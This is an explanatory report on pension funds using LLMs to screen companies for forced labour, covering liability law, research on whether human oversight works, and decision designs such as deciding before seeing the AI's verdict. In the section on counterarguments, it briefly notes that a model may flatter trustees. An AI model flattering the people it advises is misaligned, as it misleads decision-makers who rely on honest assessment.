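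An earlier experiment had a different result. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), 149 people in Germany solved logic puzzles and then decided whether a third person's pay should depend on their own answers or a substitute's. The substitute was another participant for some and an equally accurate algorithm for others. The third person could then reward or punish the decision-maker. After a failure, people who had relied on the algorithm got 0.44 euros more than people who had failed by themselves, a statistically significant difference. People who had relied on another human got 0.10 euros more, which was not significant.

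The important difference is between 0.44 and 0.10. A rough calculation from the published figures gives it a *p*-value of about 0.2, so chance could easily have produced it. Feier and colleagues call the lower punishment a first indication and ask for replications. Given this and the result from Trento, the evidence that a machine shields people from blame is weak.

Delegating a decision to a machine may also weaken other people's sense of obligation. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) reports that borrowers in a lending game were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the decision, especially to an algorithm. The borrowers' explanation was that the lender had put in little effort. Perhaps a clothing company would take a fund's demand for reform less seriously if it knew that nobody at the fund had read its file, though no one has tested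 this.

Outcome bias matters more for the pension fund. If the trustees investigate only after a scandal, they will tend to blame an officer who checked carefully but was unlucky, and they will never question one who checked nothing if no scandal follows. They could avoid this by reviewing a random sample of approvals each year, before anyone knows how the companies turn out.

### Who is liable

European financial law is quite simple on liability. In a May 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, wrote that a firm's management body remains responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The firm must still act in its clients' best interests, and ESMA lists over-reliance on AI among the risks. The statement also covers staff who use a public chatbot without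 their managers' knowledge.

The statement applies to firms that advise retail clients or manage their portfolios, so it doesn't directly cover most occupational pension funds. But the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms and most such funds since January 2025, has a similar rule for bought-in technology. A fund that uses an outside provider's software remains fully responsible for its legal obligations.

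The data provider and the developer have lighter duties towards the fund. Since July 2026, firms that sell ESG ratings in the EU have needed authorisation and have had to disclose their methods, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a method or cover raw data. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, treats software as a product. It lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a fund couldn't use it to recover an investment loss. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI. The fund would therefore have to rely mainly on its contracts, which may limit what the seller owes.

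In the United States, investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which consists of a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The Securities and Exchange Commission confirmed in 2019 that this duty applies to automated advisers too. In 2023 it proposed extra rules on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive technology, but it withdrew them in June 2025.

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) of 1974 governs private American pension plans. The people who run a plan can pass on most of the liability for investment choices by appointing an investment manager. The manager must be a registered adviser, a bank or an insurer, and must acknowledge in writing that it is a fiduciary. A program can't be any of these, so the liability stays with people and firms.

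The United Kingdom has no AI-specific rules for fund managers, and its Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it didn't plan any. The regulator relies on existing rules, including a regime that makes named senior managers responsible for parts of a firm. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This makes it harder to shift the blame onto a junior officer. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee asked the regulator to explain by the end of the year how much managers need to know about their firm's AI to meet this standard.

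### The laws about human oversight

The EU's AI Act comes closer to the problem of overreliance. Article 14 requires developers of *high-risk* AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Organisations that use such systems must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. (Whether oversight of this kind works is a question for the next section.)

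But the list of high-risk uses doesn't include investment decisions. In finance, it covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Article 14 would therefore protect someone who applies for a small loan by phone, but not the workers whose employer the pension fund is screening. A program that ranks clinics and bakeries for the community lender would probably fall outside the list too, unless it scores the owners' personal credit.

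According to The National Law Review (July 2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. The deadline for the listed uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises, but under the first two the person can still demand that a human intervene. The client of an automated adviser might use this right, but the clothing company can't, because it isn't a person. Nor can the supplier's workers, since the fund's decision isn't based on their personal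 data.

According to European data protection authorities, a decision can still be "solely" automated when a person clicks "approve". They require someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The UK loosened its version of Article 22 in 2025, but still defines solely automated decisions as those without *meaningful* human involvement. If these rules covered company screening, an officer's approval of sixty unread reports might not count as human involvement.

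### May a fund act on moral grounds?

If the program had found the forced labour, the officers might have wanted to sell simply because it was wrong. Whether they could have sold for that reason alone depends on whose money it was and where.

In the English case of *Cowan v Scargill* (1985), trustees from the miners' union wanted the miners' pension fund to avoid foreign investments and industries that competed with coal. The judge ruled that they had to put the members' interests first, which usually means their financial interests. In 2014 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, said that pension trustees may act on a non-financial concern only if they have good reason to think the members share it and the decision does not risk significant financial harm to the fund. The Commission suggested that trustees could sometimes infer the members' view, for example about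 weapons that an international treaty bans. Forced labour seems a similar case.

English charities have more freedom. In the *Butler-Sloss* case (2022), the High Court allowed trustees to exclude investments that conflict with their charity's purposes, even at some financial cost, if they reasonably weigh the conflict against that cost. The EU's pensions directive requires member states to let funds consider the long-term effects of their investments on environmental, social and governance factors, within the usual duty of prudence.

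American private pension plans have the least freedom. ERISA requires fiduciaries to act for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits, and the Supreme Court held in 2014 that "benefits" means financial benefits. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas found that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty by letting its investment manager's ESG aims influence its employees' pension plan. A plan can't give up returns just because forced labour is wrong, but it can still sell its shares in the clothing company if it honestly expects a scandal to lower their price.

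A screening program that reports only financially material risks may therefore suit an American plan but leave the trustees of a British one without facts they are allowed to act on. The first half of the Law Commission's test requires British trustees to have good reason to think that their members share a concern. An LLM could summarise a survey of the members, but without a survey or similar evidence, its guess about their views would hardly be a good reason.

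So the law mostly settles who is liable in the clothing company's case. The fund and the people who run it answer to regulators and members for the decision, and can't transfer that duty to the program. How much they have to pay, if anything, depends on whether they took reasonable care, because courts generally judge prudence by how a decision was made rather than by how it turned out. Records of tests, deadlines and checks would help the fund defend itself.

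The same records could exist at a fund where nobody had thought about the workers. Outside the rules on personal data, the law doesn't generally require a person to weigh the moral reasons before a fund keeps a company's shares. If the program had been right and the company innocent, the fund would not have been legally liable, even though no one there had considered whether it ought to own the shares.

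## Does putting a human in the loop work?

Lawmakers and firms often respond to worries about automated decisions by putting a person in charge of the machine, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. Whether that person prevents harm depends on what they can do and which of the machine's mistakes reach them.

### Three jobs with one name

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when necessary, to reduce the risks of using it. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. A fund therefore can't show that its oversight works just by showing that it has appointed someone to do it.

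People use "oversight" for at least three different jobs. A person *in the loop* must approve each output before it takes effect. A person *on the loop* watches a system that acts by itself, and may step in. A person *over the loop* only sets the rules and looks at the overall results. At the pension fund, each job would make different demands:

| Job | What the person must see | What they must know | What they must be free to do |
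|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each output | The documents behind each verdict, including verdicts that clear a company | How suppliers hide forced labour | Reject the verdict, and take the time to check it |
| Watch and intervene | Trades as they happen, with the reasons for them | What normal operation looks like, and which mistakes are hard to undo | Stop the program without asking anyone first |
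| Set the rules | Error rates and a sample of individual cases | What the thresholds and weights do to actual companies | Change the rules or withdraw the program |

The last job is the cheapest per company, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whoever does it sees harm to individuals late. The trustees might learn from an annual report that the program misses one guilty company in ten, by which time the fund has owned those companies for a year.

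An officer with sixty names to clear by Friday has too little time for real oversight. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

### What the reviewer never sees

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may see only some of the mistakes. Norway's fund holds shares in about 7,200 companies, according to Reuters. The other numbers here are invented. Suppose that 2 percent of the companies, or 144, seriously breach the fund's standards, and that a program flags 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

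| | In serious breach | Not in breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 130 | 353 | 483 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 6,703 | 6,717 |
| Total | 144 | 7,056 | 7,200 |

Innocent companies outnumber guilty ones by 49 to 1, so only about 27 percent of the flags are right, even though the program seems quite accurate. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each flag needs about 80 hours to get through them.

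Suppose the reviewer correctly clears 90 percent of the false alarms, leaving 35, but wrongly clears 20 percent of the true flags, which is 26 companies. The fund makes 75 mistakes instead of the 367 it would make if it acted on every flag, so its accuracy rises from about 95 to 99 percent. But the number of companies in breach that stay in the portfolio rises from 14 to 40.

Someone who reviews the program's flags can protect companies from false accusations, but not the workers at the 14 companies the program missed, because the reviewer never sees those companies. Even a perfect reviewer would leave all 14 in the portfolio, and every real reviewer will add a few more by rejecting correct flags. A fund that reports only its overall accuracy will count this as a success.

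If the reviewer also had to approve the clean reports, the 14 companies would be included, but scattered among 6,717 reports. Someone who investigated 100 of these at random, without making a mistake, would have roughly a one in five chance of finding at least one company in breach. The reports wouldn't help much either, because "no sign of forced labour" can be checked only by searching again, whereas a flag usually names something to check, such as a factory or a newspaper article.

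The real Norwegian fund has other ways of finding such companies, including the market and sector studies that led to 22 of its decisions in 2025 to sell or not to invest. Norges Bank Investment Management doesn't report whether its LLM had missed any of those companies, which would help show how well each method catches what the other misses.

### Bainbridge's impossible task

The worry about human monitors is much older than LLMs. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can, and leave the operators with whatever the designers couldn't automate. The operators' job is then usually to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

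Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a source for more than about half an hour if very little happens there. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also struggle to take over, because unused skills fade and the situation is unusual by the time they have to step in. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

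Bainbridge's deepest objection is that an organisation installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are acceptable. She calls this an "impossible task". If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how it could be good enough to check them.

Checking a program's judgement is impossible only if the person has nothing to add. A plant operator reads the same instruments as the computer and may have seconds to act, whereas a pension fund officer has days and can telephone a trade union. An officer who only rereads the documents the program used is much closer to the operator's position.

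Bainbridge also thought that automatic systems should fail obviously, so that people notice. LLMs often don't, because a report that wrongly finds no problems can be as fluent as a correct one.

### Forty-one policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that overseers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information instead of depending on its advice.

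Green argues that overseers often already have the first of these but tend to use it badly, and that the other two are hard to achieve or don't help. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust it more when it was wrong. However, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

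The police officers were wrong about a fact, since either the camera had found the right person or it hadn't. The judges are a harder case. A judge who detains someone with a low risk score might be giving weight to something that the score leaves out, and we can't call this a mistake without saying what the judge ought to have considered. (Treating Black defendants more harshly at the same score is difficult to defend on any account.)

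Green accepts that risk scores leave out things that matter, but doubts that people make up for the omissions. In simulated court decisions, judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score. Something similar could happen at a fund whose program reports only financially material risks. Officers who read "financial risk: low" all day may come to care less about the workers, even if every report is accurate. This would differ from automation bias in the usual sense, which involves following a wrong report.

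Having an overseer can also make a poor system seem acceptable. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green wants government agencies to show that their planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. A fund's members could reasonably ask for the same evidence.

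### Overseers who had been warned

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist an AI that they knew might discriminate. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well at each.

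Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to "hire" or "lend to" from 12 pairs of these people. Their pay depended on how one of their choices had performed. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

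Professionals who were warned about the generic AI followed it no less than the others followed the fair AI. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce bias about nationality.

The professionals often didn't follow even a clear recommendation. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time, but on average those with an AI earned no more than those without one. They didn't follow either AI often enough to benefit from its accuracy, although they took enough of the generic AI's advice to discriminate against women.

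On this evidence, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. But nobody had told these professionals that preventing discrimination was their job, and they had a financial reason to accept advice that predicted performance well. People with clear instructions and flat pay might do better. The experiment is still a realistic warning for investors, who also earn performance pay. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

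### Better than whom?

The first lesson in the CFA Institute's *AI in Investment Management* (2025) is that human plus machine is a stronger formula for decision quality. Whether that is true depends on the comparison. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In 2026 they published an update on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the first review. The table gives the average difference in performance as a multiple of the typical spread of results:

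| Human and AI together, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The human or the AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People with AI usually do better than people without it, but on average they do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. A fund that compares its officers' decisions before and after they got the program will see the improvement, but may never learn that the program alone would have done better.

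The second comparison is demanding because a fund doesn't always know beforehand which of the two is better. It also gives the single performer a slight advantage, since the researchers picked the winner after seeing the results and some winners were lucky. Results varied greatly between experiments, so a fund can't use either average to predict what will happen in its own case.

The conditions are more informative than the averages. In the 2024 review, combinations beat both partners when the human was the better one alone (+0.46) and fell short of the AI when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

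| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If the person's and the AI's errors were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right on 95 percent of the birds and 88 percent of the reviews. People came close to that limit with the birds. With the reviews, they would have done better by accepting every answer from the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

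As LLMs become better than officers at finding forced labour in documents, the officers' corrections become more likely to do harm. Officers with their own sources may still outperform LLMs on the companies those sources cover, but a fund would have to measure this separately for those companies.

The 2026 update mostly confirms the earlier pattern. The two estimates in the bottom row of the first table are too uncertain to show that human-AI combinations have got worse, and the newer one rests on only 171 results. The one finding that changed is that AI explanations, which had no detectable benefit in the earlier review, were associated with larger gains over the human alone. Combinations also did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues say their analysis can't establish what caused this.

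The update also has an oversight problem. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second AI system checked more, but the researchers acknowledge that different models can make similar errors.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of human judges using an AI they knew was usually but not always right, and concludes that helping such judges is far from simple. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) states that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. An officer who has reviewed real companies for years might do better than participants in such studies because of experience, or worse because of boredom.

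### Oversight without extra accuracy

A fund may want a person in charge even if that person doesn't make its decisions more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the right goal may be for a human and an AI together to do better than the human alone. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, links human oversight to fairness, in which it includes accountability, empathy and freedom from discrimination. Bainbridge noted long ago that the public might not accept high-risk systems without a human component.

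One reason to put a human in the loop is accountability, since somebody should be able to explain the decision to the members. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two conditions for this responsibility. *Tracking* means that the system responds to a person's reasons, and *tracing* means that its behaviour leads back to someone who understood and could influence it. Having an officer sign reports without reading them meets neither condition.

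Another reason to keep a human in the loop is to let people contest decisions. A company that the fund has wrongly excluded needs somebody who will reopen its case, look at evidence from outside the program and admit a mistake. So does a trade union that knows about the locked doors. But the chance to contest a decision mainly helps those who know about it, and the workers at a company that the program cleared may never learn that the fund owns its shares.

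The fund may also want someone who can stop the program when it starts doing something nobody intended. This person needs to recognise the problem and have the authority to act at once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding a system shouldn't damage the overseer's career. If the fund judges officers by how many names they clear, it discourages them from using that authority.

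None of these reasons requires a person to approve every output. The trustees who chose the program can answer to the members for that choice, an appeals officer can reopen cases, and someone supervising the program can stop the trading. If individual approval makes the fund miss more companies in breach, as in the invented example, some of the harm from reassuring the members this way falls on workers.

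The defence is much stronger when the decision is about values, because trustees who overrule the program's ranking of the two mines give up no accuracy. But they have to be willing to choose the other mine and, if they follow the program, to explain to the villagers why they didn't.

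## How can the process be designed so that human judgement counts?

The officer with sixty names to clear by Friday approves every company but has little influence on what the fund owns. The fund could change this by rearranging the work, for example by changing when the officer sees the program's verdict, which companies the officer investigates, and who weighs the values. This kind of arrangement is a *decision design*. Here are eight measures it could include:

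| Measure | Mistake it should prevent | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own view first | Adopting the program's verdict without thinking | Experiments with mixed results |
| Prompts that force reflection | Skimming a fluent report | Experiments with mixed results |
| Asking the machine for the case against | Hearing only what one already believes | Limited evidence, some of it worrying |
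| Checking a random sample of unflagged companies | Missing whatever the program missed | Argument alone |
| Written reasons for accepting as well as overruling | Accepting because it is easier | Argument alone |
| Sending value conflicts to a committee | Letting a score or one officer settle them | Argument alone |
| Regular practice without the machine | Losing the skill needed to check it | Argument alone |
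| A right to stop | Seeing a problem and being unable to act | Argument alone |

"Argument alone" means that the mistake may be real and well documented, but there seems to be no published test of the remedy.

### Deciding before looking

People who see a machine's answer first tend to start from it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three *cognitive forcing functions* meant to interrupt this tendency. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient contained the most carbohydrate and what should replace it. A simulated AI gave advice, but misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people had to answer before they saw the advice, and could then revise their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, and others had to click a button to see it. The comparison groups either saw the advice and an explanation immediately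 or had no AI.

When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people followed it 48 percent of the time with forcing and 64 percent with only an explanation. They found the right ingredient 27 percent of the time with forcing and 8 percent with only an explanation. People without AI found it 49 percent of the time, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost with only an explanation. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

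Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy across all the meals (57 percent, compared with 56). Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. A rough calculation from the averages puts their accuracy in those cases at 67 percent with forcing and 72 percent without. If the same rates held for a program that assessed 1,000 companies and was right about 980, forcing would prevent about 4 errors and cause about 49. These rates won't carry over exactly to a fund, and the loss is less certain than the gain. But forcing becomes harder to justify by accuracy alone as the program improves.

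*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter separation. A person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this method with ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and recognising false headlines. This method was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

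The gain came from cases where the person and the AI disagreed. When the AI's advice contradicted their own answer, people adopted it only 34 percent of the time if it was right and rejected it 80 percent of the time if it was wrong. Independent tiebreakers sided with the AI 71 percent of the time when it was right but rejected its answer only 47 percent of the time when it was wrong. Because the AI was right in 77 percent of all cases, siding with it more often helped more than it hurt.

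In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, by contrast, people followed four in five of the wrong answers they got from a chatbot. They could ask it before forming their own answer, which may explain much of the difference. Writing down a view first could therefore end overreliance but cause underreliance.

The separation has other drawbacks. In the datasets, 22 to 49 percent of cases needed a second person. The separation also gives no protection when the officer and the program both clear a guilty company, because nobody checks the case again. This will happen often if both use the same documents, so the officer needs sources that the program doesn't have.

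Writing one's own answer first can also be too much work. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), some people had to read a conversation and a document and write a reply before seeing the AI's version. Those who could skip this step used more of the AI's text, but the step didn't undo the harm the AI did to their work, and people found it too much effort. Judging a supplier from a thick file is probably closer to this task than to choosing an ingredient.

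### Prompts and counterarguments

Newer experiments have tested questions that a person must answer while reviewing an AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no prompt.

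Participants who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered "what if" questions accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group with no prompt. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions prompt was associated with less accurate feedback than no prompt. The abstract's claim that this prompt reduced overreliance most is therefore shaky. Participants also rated the "what if" prompt as more helpful, so a fund that asked its officers which prompt they preferred might choose the wrong one.

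*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. It also cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. These results suggest that a fund should make checking easier instead of adding questions. If the program links each claim to the newspaper sentence that supports it, an officer can check a flag in a minute, but can't check a report without flags that quickly.

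Trustees can also ask the model for the best argument against the decision they are leaning towards, since it may otherwise flatter them. A person can do this too, but *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that a devil's advocate appointed by the group lacks authenticity and may lose the group's acceptance. An LLM doesn't run that second risk, because it isn't a member of the group. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) built an LLM devil's advocate for groups weighing another AI's advice. According to *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025), people perceived it as a useful collaborator, but perceived usefulness is weak evidence, as the prompts experiment shows.

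*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) gave younger and older adults two well-known moral dilemmas, in which one can save several people from a runaway trolley at the cost of one life, either by pulling a switch or by pushing somebody off a footbridge. After reading an LLM's counterarguments, 32 percent of participants reversed their judgement about the switch and 37 percent reversed it about the footbridge. The study didn't test counterarguments from people, and changing one's mind after a good argument isn't a mistake. But the result is worrying, because if an LLM can get about a third of people to reverse their judgement, a vote could depend on which side the LLM argued against.

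The trustees could reduce this danger by writing down provisional votes and then asking the model for the case against each option, at equal length. Its arguments would still omit any factory it hadn't found. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) gives another reason for care. In its experiment, some people made a choice and then read why it was worse than the AI's choice. They over-relied on the AI about as much as people who got an ordinary explanation, perhaps because the contrastive explanation was so persuasive.

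### Looking where the program found nothing

The fund also has to investigate some companies that the program cleared, because reviewing flags more carefully won't reveal the ones it missed.

In the earlier invented example, with 14 wrongly cleared companies among 6,717, the fund would have to investigate about 1,300 at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If it investigated 100 and found none, it could conclude only that the program had probably missed no more than about 200.

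The fund could do better by using what it knows about risk to choose which companies to investigate. Suppose that 10 of the 14 are among 700 companies in industries and countries where forced labour is common. Investigating 100 of those 700 would give the fund a nearly 80 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10. But the fund should still check some companies completely at random, because its view of the risk may have the same blind spots as the program. All these checks would be expensive, because each one requires a real investigation and not another look at the program's documents.

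### Reasons, committees, practice and stops

Many procedures require an explanation only from someone who overrules the machine, which makes accepting its verdict easier. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose that accountants justify accepting the AI's advice as well as rejecting it. The accountant records an independent estimate, then sees the AI's output with its sources, verifies it, and signs a conclusion explaining which advice they accepted and which they rejected. Huang, Xiao and Wang have not tested whether this improves accountants' judgement, and they warn that compulsory checking can become a formality and that accountants may anchor on a mistaken first estimate.

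In a test on three banks' annual reports, a search tool put the right page among its first three results for each of 18 figures. But finding the page doesn't verify the claim. An officer who opens a newspaper article about a factory still has to read it and find out whether the factory is the supplier's.

Value conflicts, including the hard choices that Chang describes, could go to a committee, but somebody must recognise them first. Huang and colleagues classify work as evaluative if accepting the result requires choosing between defensible assumptions, judging a source's credibility or weighing competing interpretations. When two people applied these rules to 20 invented cases, they agreed on a single label, evaluative or information-intensive, for only 12. A fund should therefore expect many unclear cases and send those to people as well. It should also let officers and outsiders refer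 a case, in case the program fails to detect the conflict. A committee takes time, and it adds little judgement if it sees only a recommendation to sign.

*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) discusses the possibility that a person performs better with AI while becoming worse alone. To guard against this, the officers could investigate a few companies each month without the program. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) proposes something similar for measurement, in which a person alone or an AI alone repeats some randomly chosen tasks. In its clinical data, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but not better than the AI alone. Repeating cases alone could also give the officers practice, but it takes expert time, and nobody knows how much practice is enough to keep a skill.

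A right to stop would let an officer who notices that something has gone wrong halt one sale, or the whole program, without first getting permission. The fund must also decide what happens during a stop. If it keeps buying the clothing company's shares, the stop favours the company, so a reasonable default would be to neither buy nor sell them. Some stops will be mistaken, and if the fund punishes officers for these, they will soon no longer use the right at all.

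### Proposals for investors

*Design Beats Luck* (Zilic et al., CFA Institute, 2025) classifies AI agents, which are programs that can act as well as answer questions, by three criteria. The first is the stage of the investment process where the agent works, which can be generating ideas, assessing them, deciding, executing or monitoring. The second is whether it gives the firm better information, better analysis or more discipline. The third is how uncertain its conditions are, from measurable risk to radical ambiguity. The paper's main rule is that "decision rights must remain proportional to interpretability".

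Such a list would help the pension fund notice that its "monitoring" program has in practice begun to make decisions. But the classification does not take into account whether a decision has a moral side. A score that gives emissions a weight of 60 percent is easy to interpret, so the rule would seem to allow the score to determine the choice between the two mines, even though people disagree about that weight. The article also reports no test showing that firms decide better with the classification.

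Panthera has a commercial interest here because it sells decision systems. The article uses Panthera's Decision GPS platform as its example for the decision stage, and one co-author, Markus Schuller, founded the company. His research also supports the case for "decision design" in CFA Institute's *What Is the Future of Investing?* (2025), which argues that training investors to notice their biases doesn't work and that firms need better decision systems. Firms could accept this conclusion and design their own systems.

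CFA Institute's *Decision Architecture* (2026), which also cites Panthera's work, compares investment firms with factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors but kept the old layout. Output rose sharply only when owners redesigned the whole factory. The essay recommends using AI as an adversarial collaborator that exposes hidden assumptions and makes people consider counterfactuals. Ghosh and colleagues compared prompts for roughly these two tasks and found significantly different results, so the details of a redesign matter.

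A trial of AI in merger decisions may eventually provide better evidence, though about commercial success rather than right and wrong. Researchers at Bocconi University in Milan planned to have at least 400 managers assess a real acquisition in spring 2026, using web search, ChatGPT or a specialised AI that applies a theory of strategy. The main test of accuracy compares the managers' forecasts with how the business does over three years, so it can't be complete before late 2028.

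Zellner and Devitt advise faith-based investors about the companies they own, and much of that advice would also work for a fund's own program. They want investors to ask whether a system is fair, whether outsiders can understand and challenge its decisions, and which named executive will answer for harm. They also suggest that trustees ask how they would learn that a company had breached one of their ethical limits. Trustees of the pension fund who asked this would soon find that nobody investigates the companies the program clears.

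They recommend a short annual report on what managers excluded, whom they engaged with, what changed and what remains unresolved. A five-person foundation could produce one. Investors in a pooled fund can't set its rules, so they have to check its policy before buying, and leave if the fund stops following it. The advice is sensible and cheap to follow, but it too is untested.

The Raven Indigenous Outcomes Fund, which invests alongside Indigenous communities in North America, gives the decision to the people it affects. ImpactAlpha's *An Indigenous investor's 'net impact' lens on AI* describes a tool the fund is building to help a community turn its aims into measurable outcomes and the documents investors expect. The tool "does not decide", and a person on the community's side leads every decision. The fund promises that before each new use of AI it will weigh in writing the harms that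 use would add, such as electricity demand and the exposure of community knowledge, against the benefits. It also thinks communities should be able to change the terms later or withdraw, which is close to a right to stop.

However, a tool can shape a decision without making it, and Raven itself raises the concern that this one could shape communities' thinking in unintended ways. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) explores a related role, in which an AI helps people reason for themselves instead of recommending an answer. That role would suit the pension fund's committee, but the same concern would apply.

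### One exclusion, from flag to publication

Suppose the program finds a local newspaper article about locked doors at a factory that supplies the clothing company. The fund could handle the case as follows.

The first step is to gather the facts. The program puts the company's file in an officer's queue, mixed with files on companies it didn't flag. The officer sees the documents but not the program's verdict. An article about locked doors strongly hints that the program flagged the company, but the officer can't assume that the program cleared a file because it looks harmless. Mixing the files also means that the fund checks unflagged companies as part of the same work. The officer phones a trade union, which confirms the article. The officer then writes "forced labour likely" before opening the program's report. The fund records both verdicts, the sources for each, and the officer's reasons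 for agreeing. If the officer and the program had disagreed, a second officer would have judged the file without seeing either verdict.

The fund then sends its evidence to the company, which replies that it stopped using the factory in March. The union produces a delivery note from June, and the fund adds both the reply and the note to the file.

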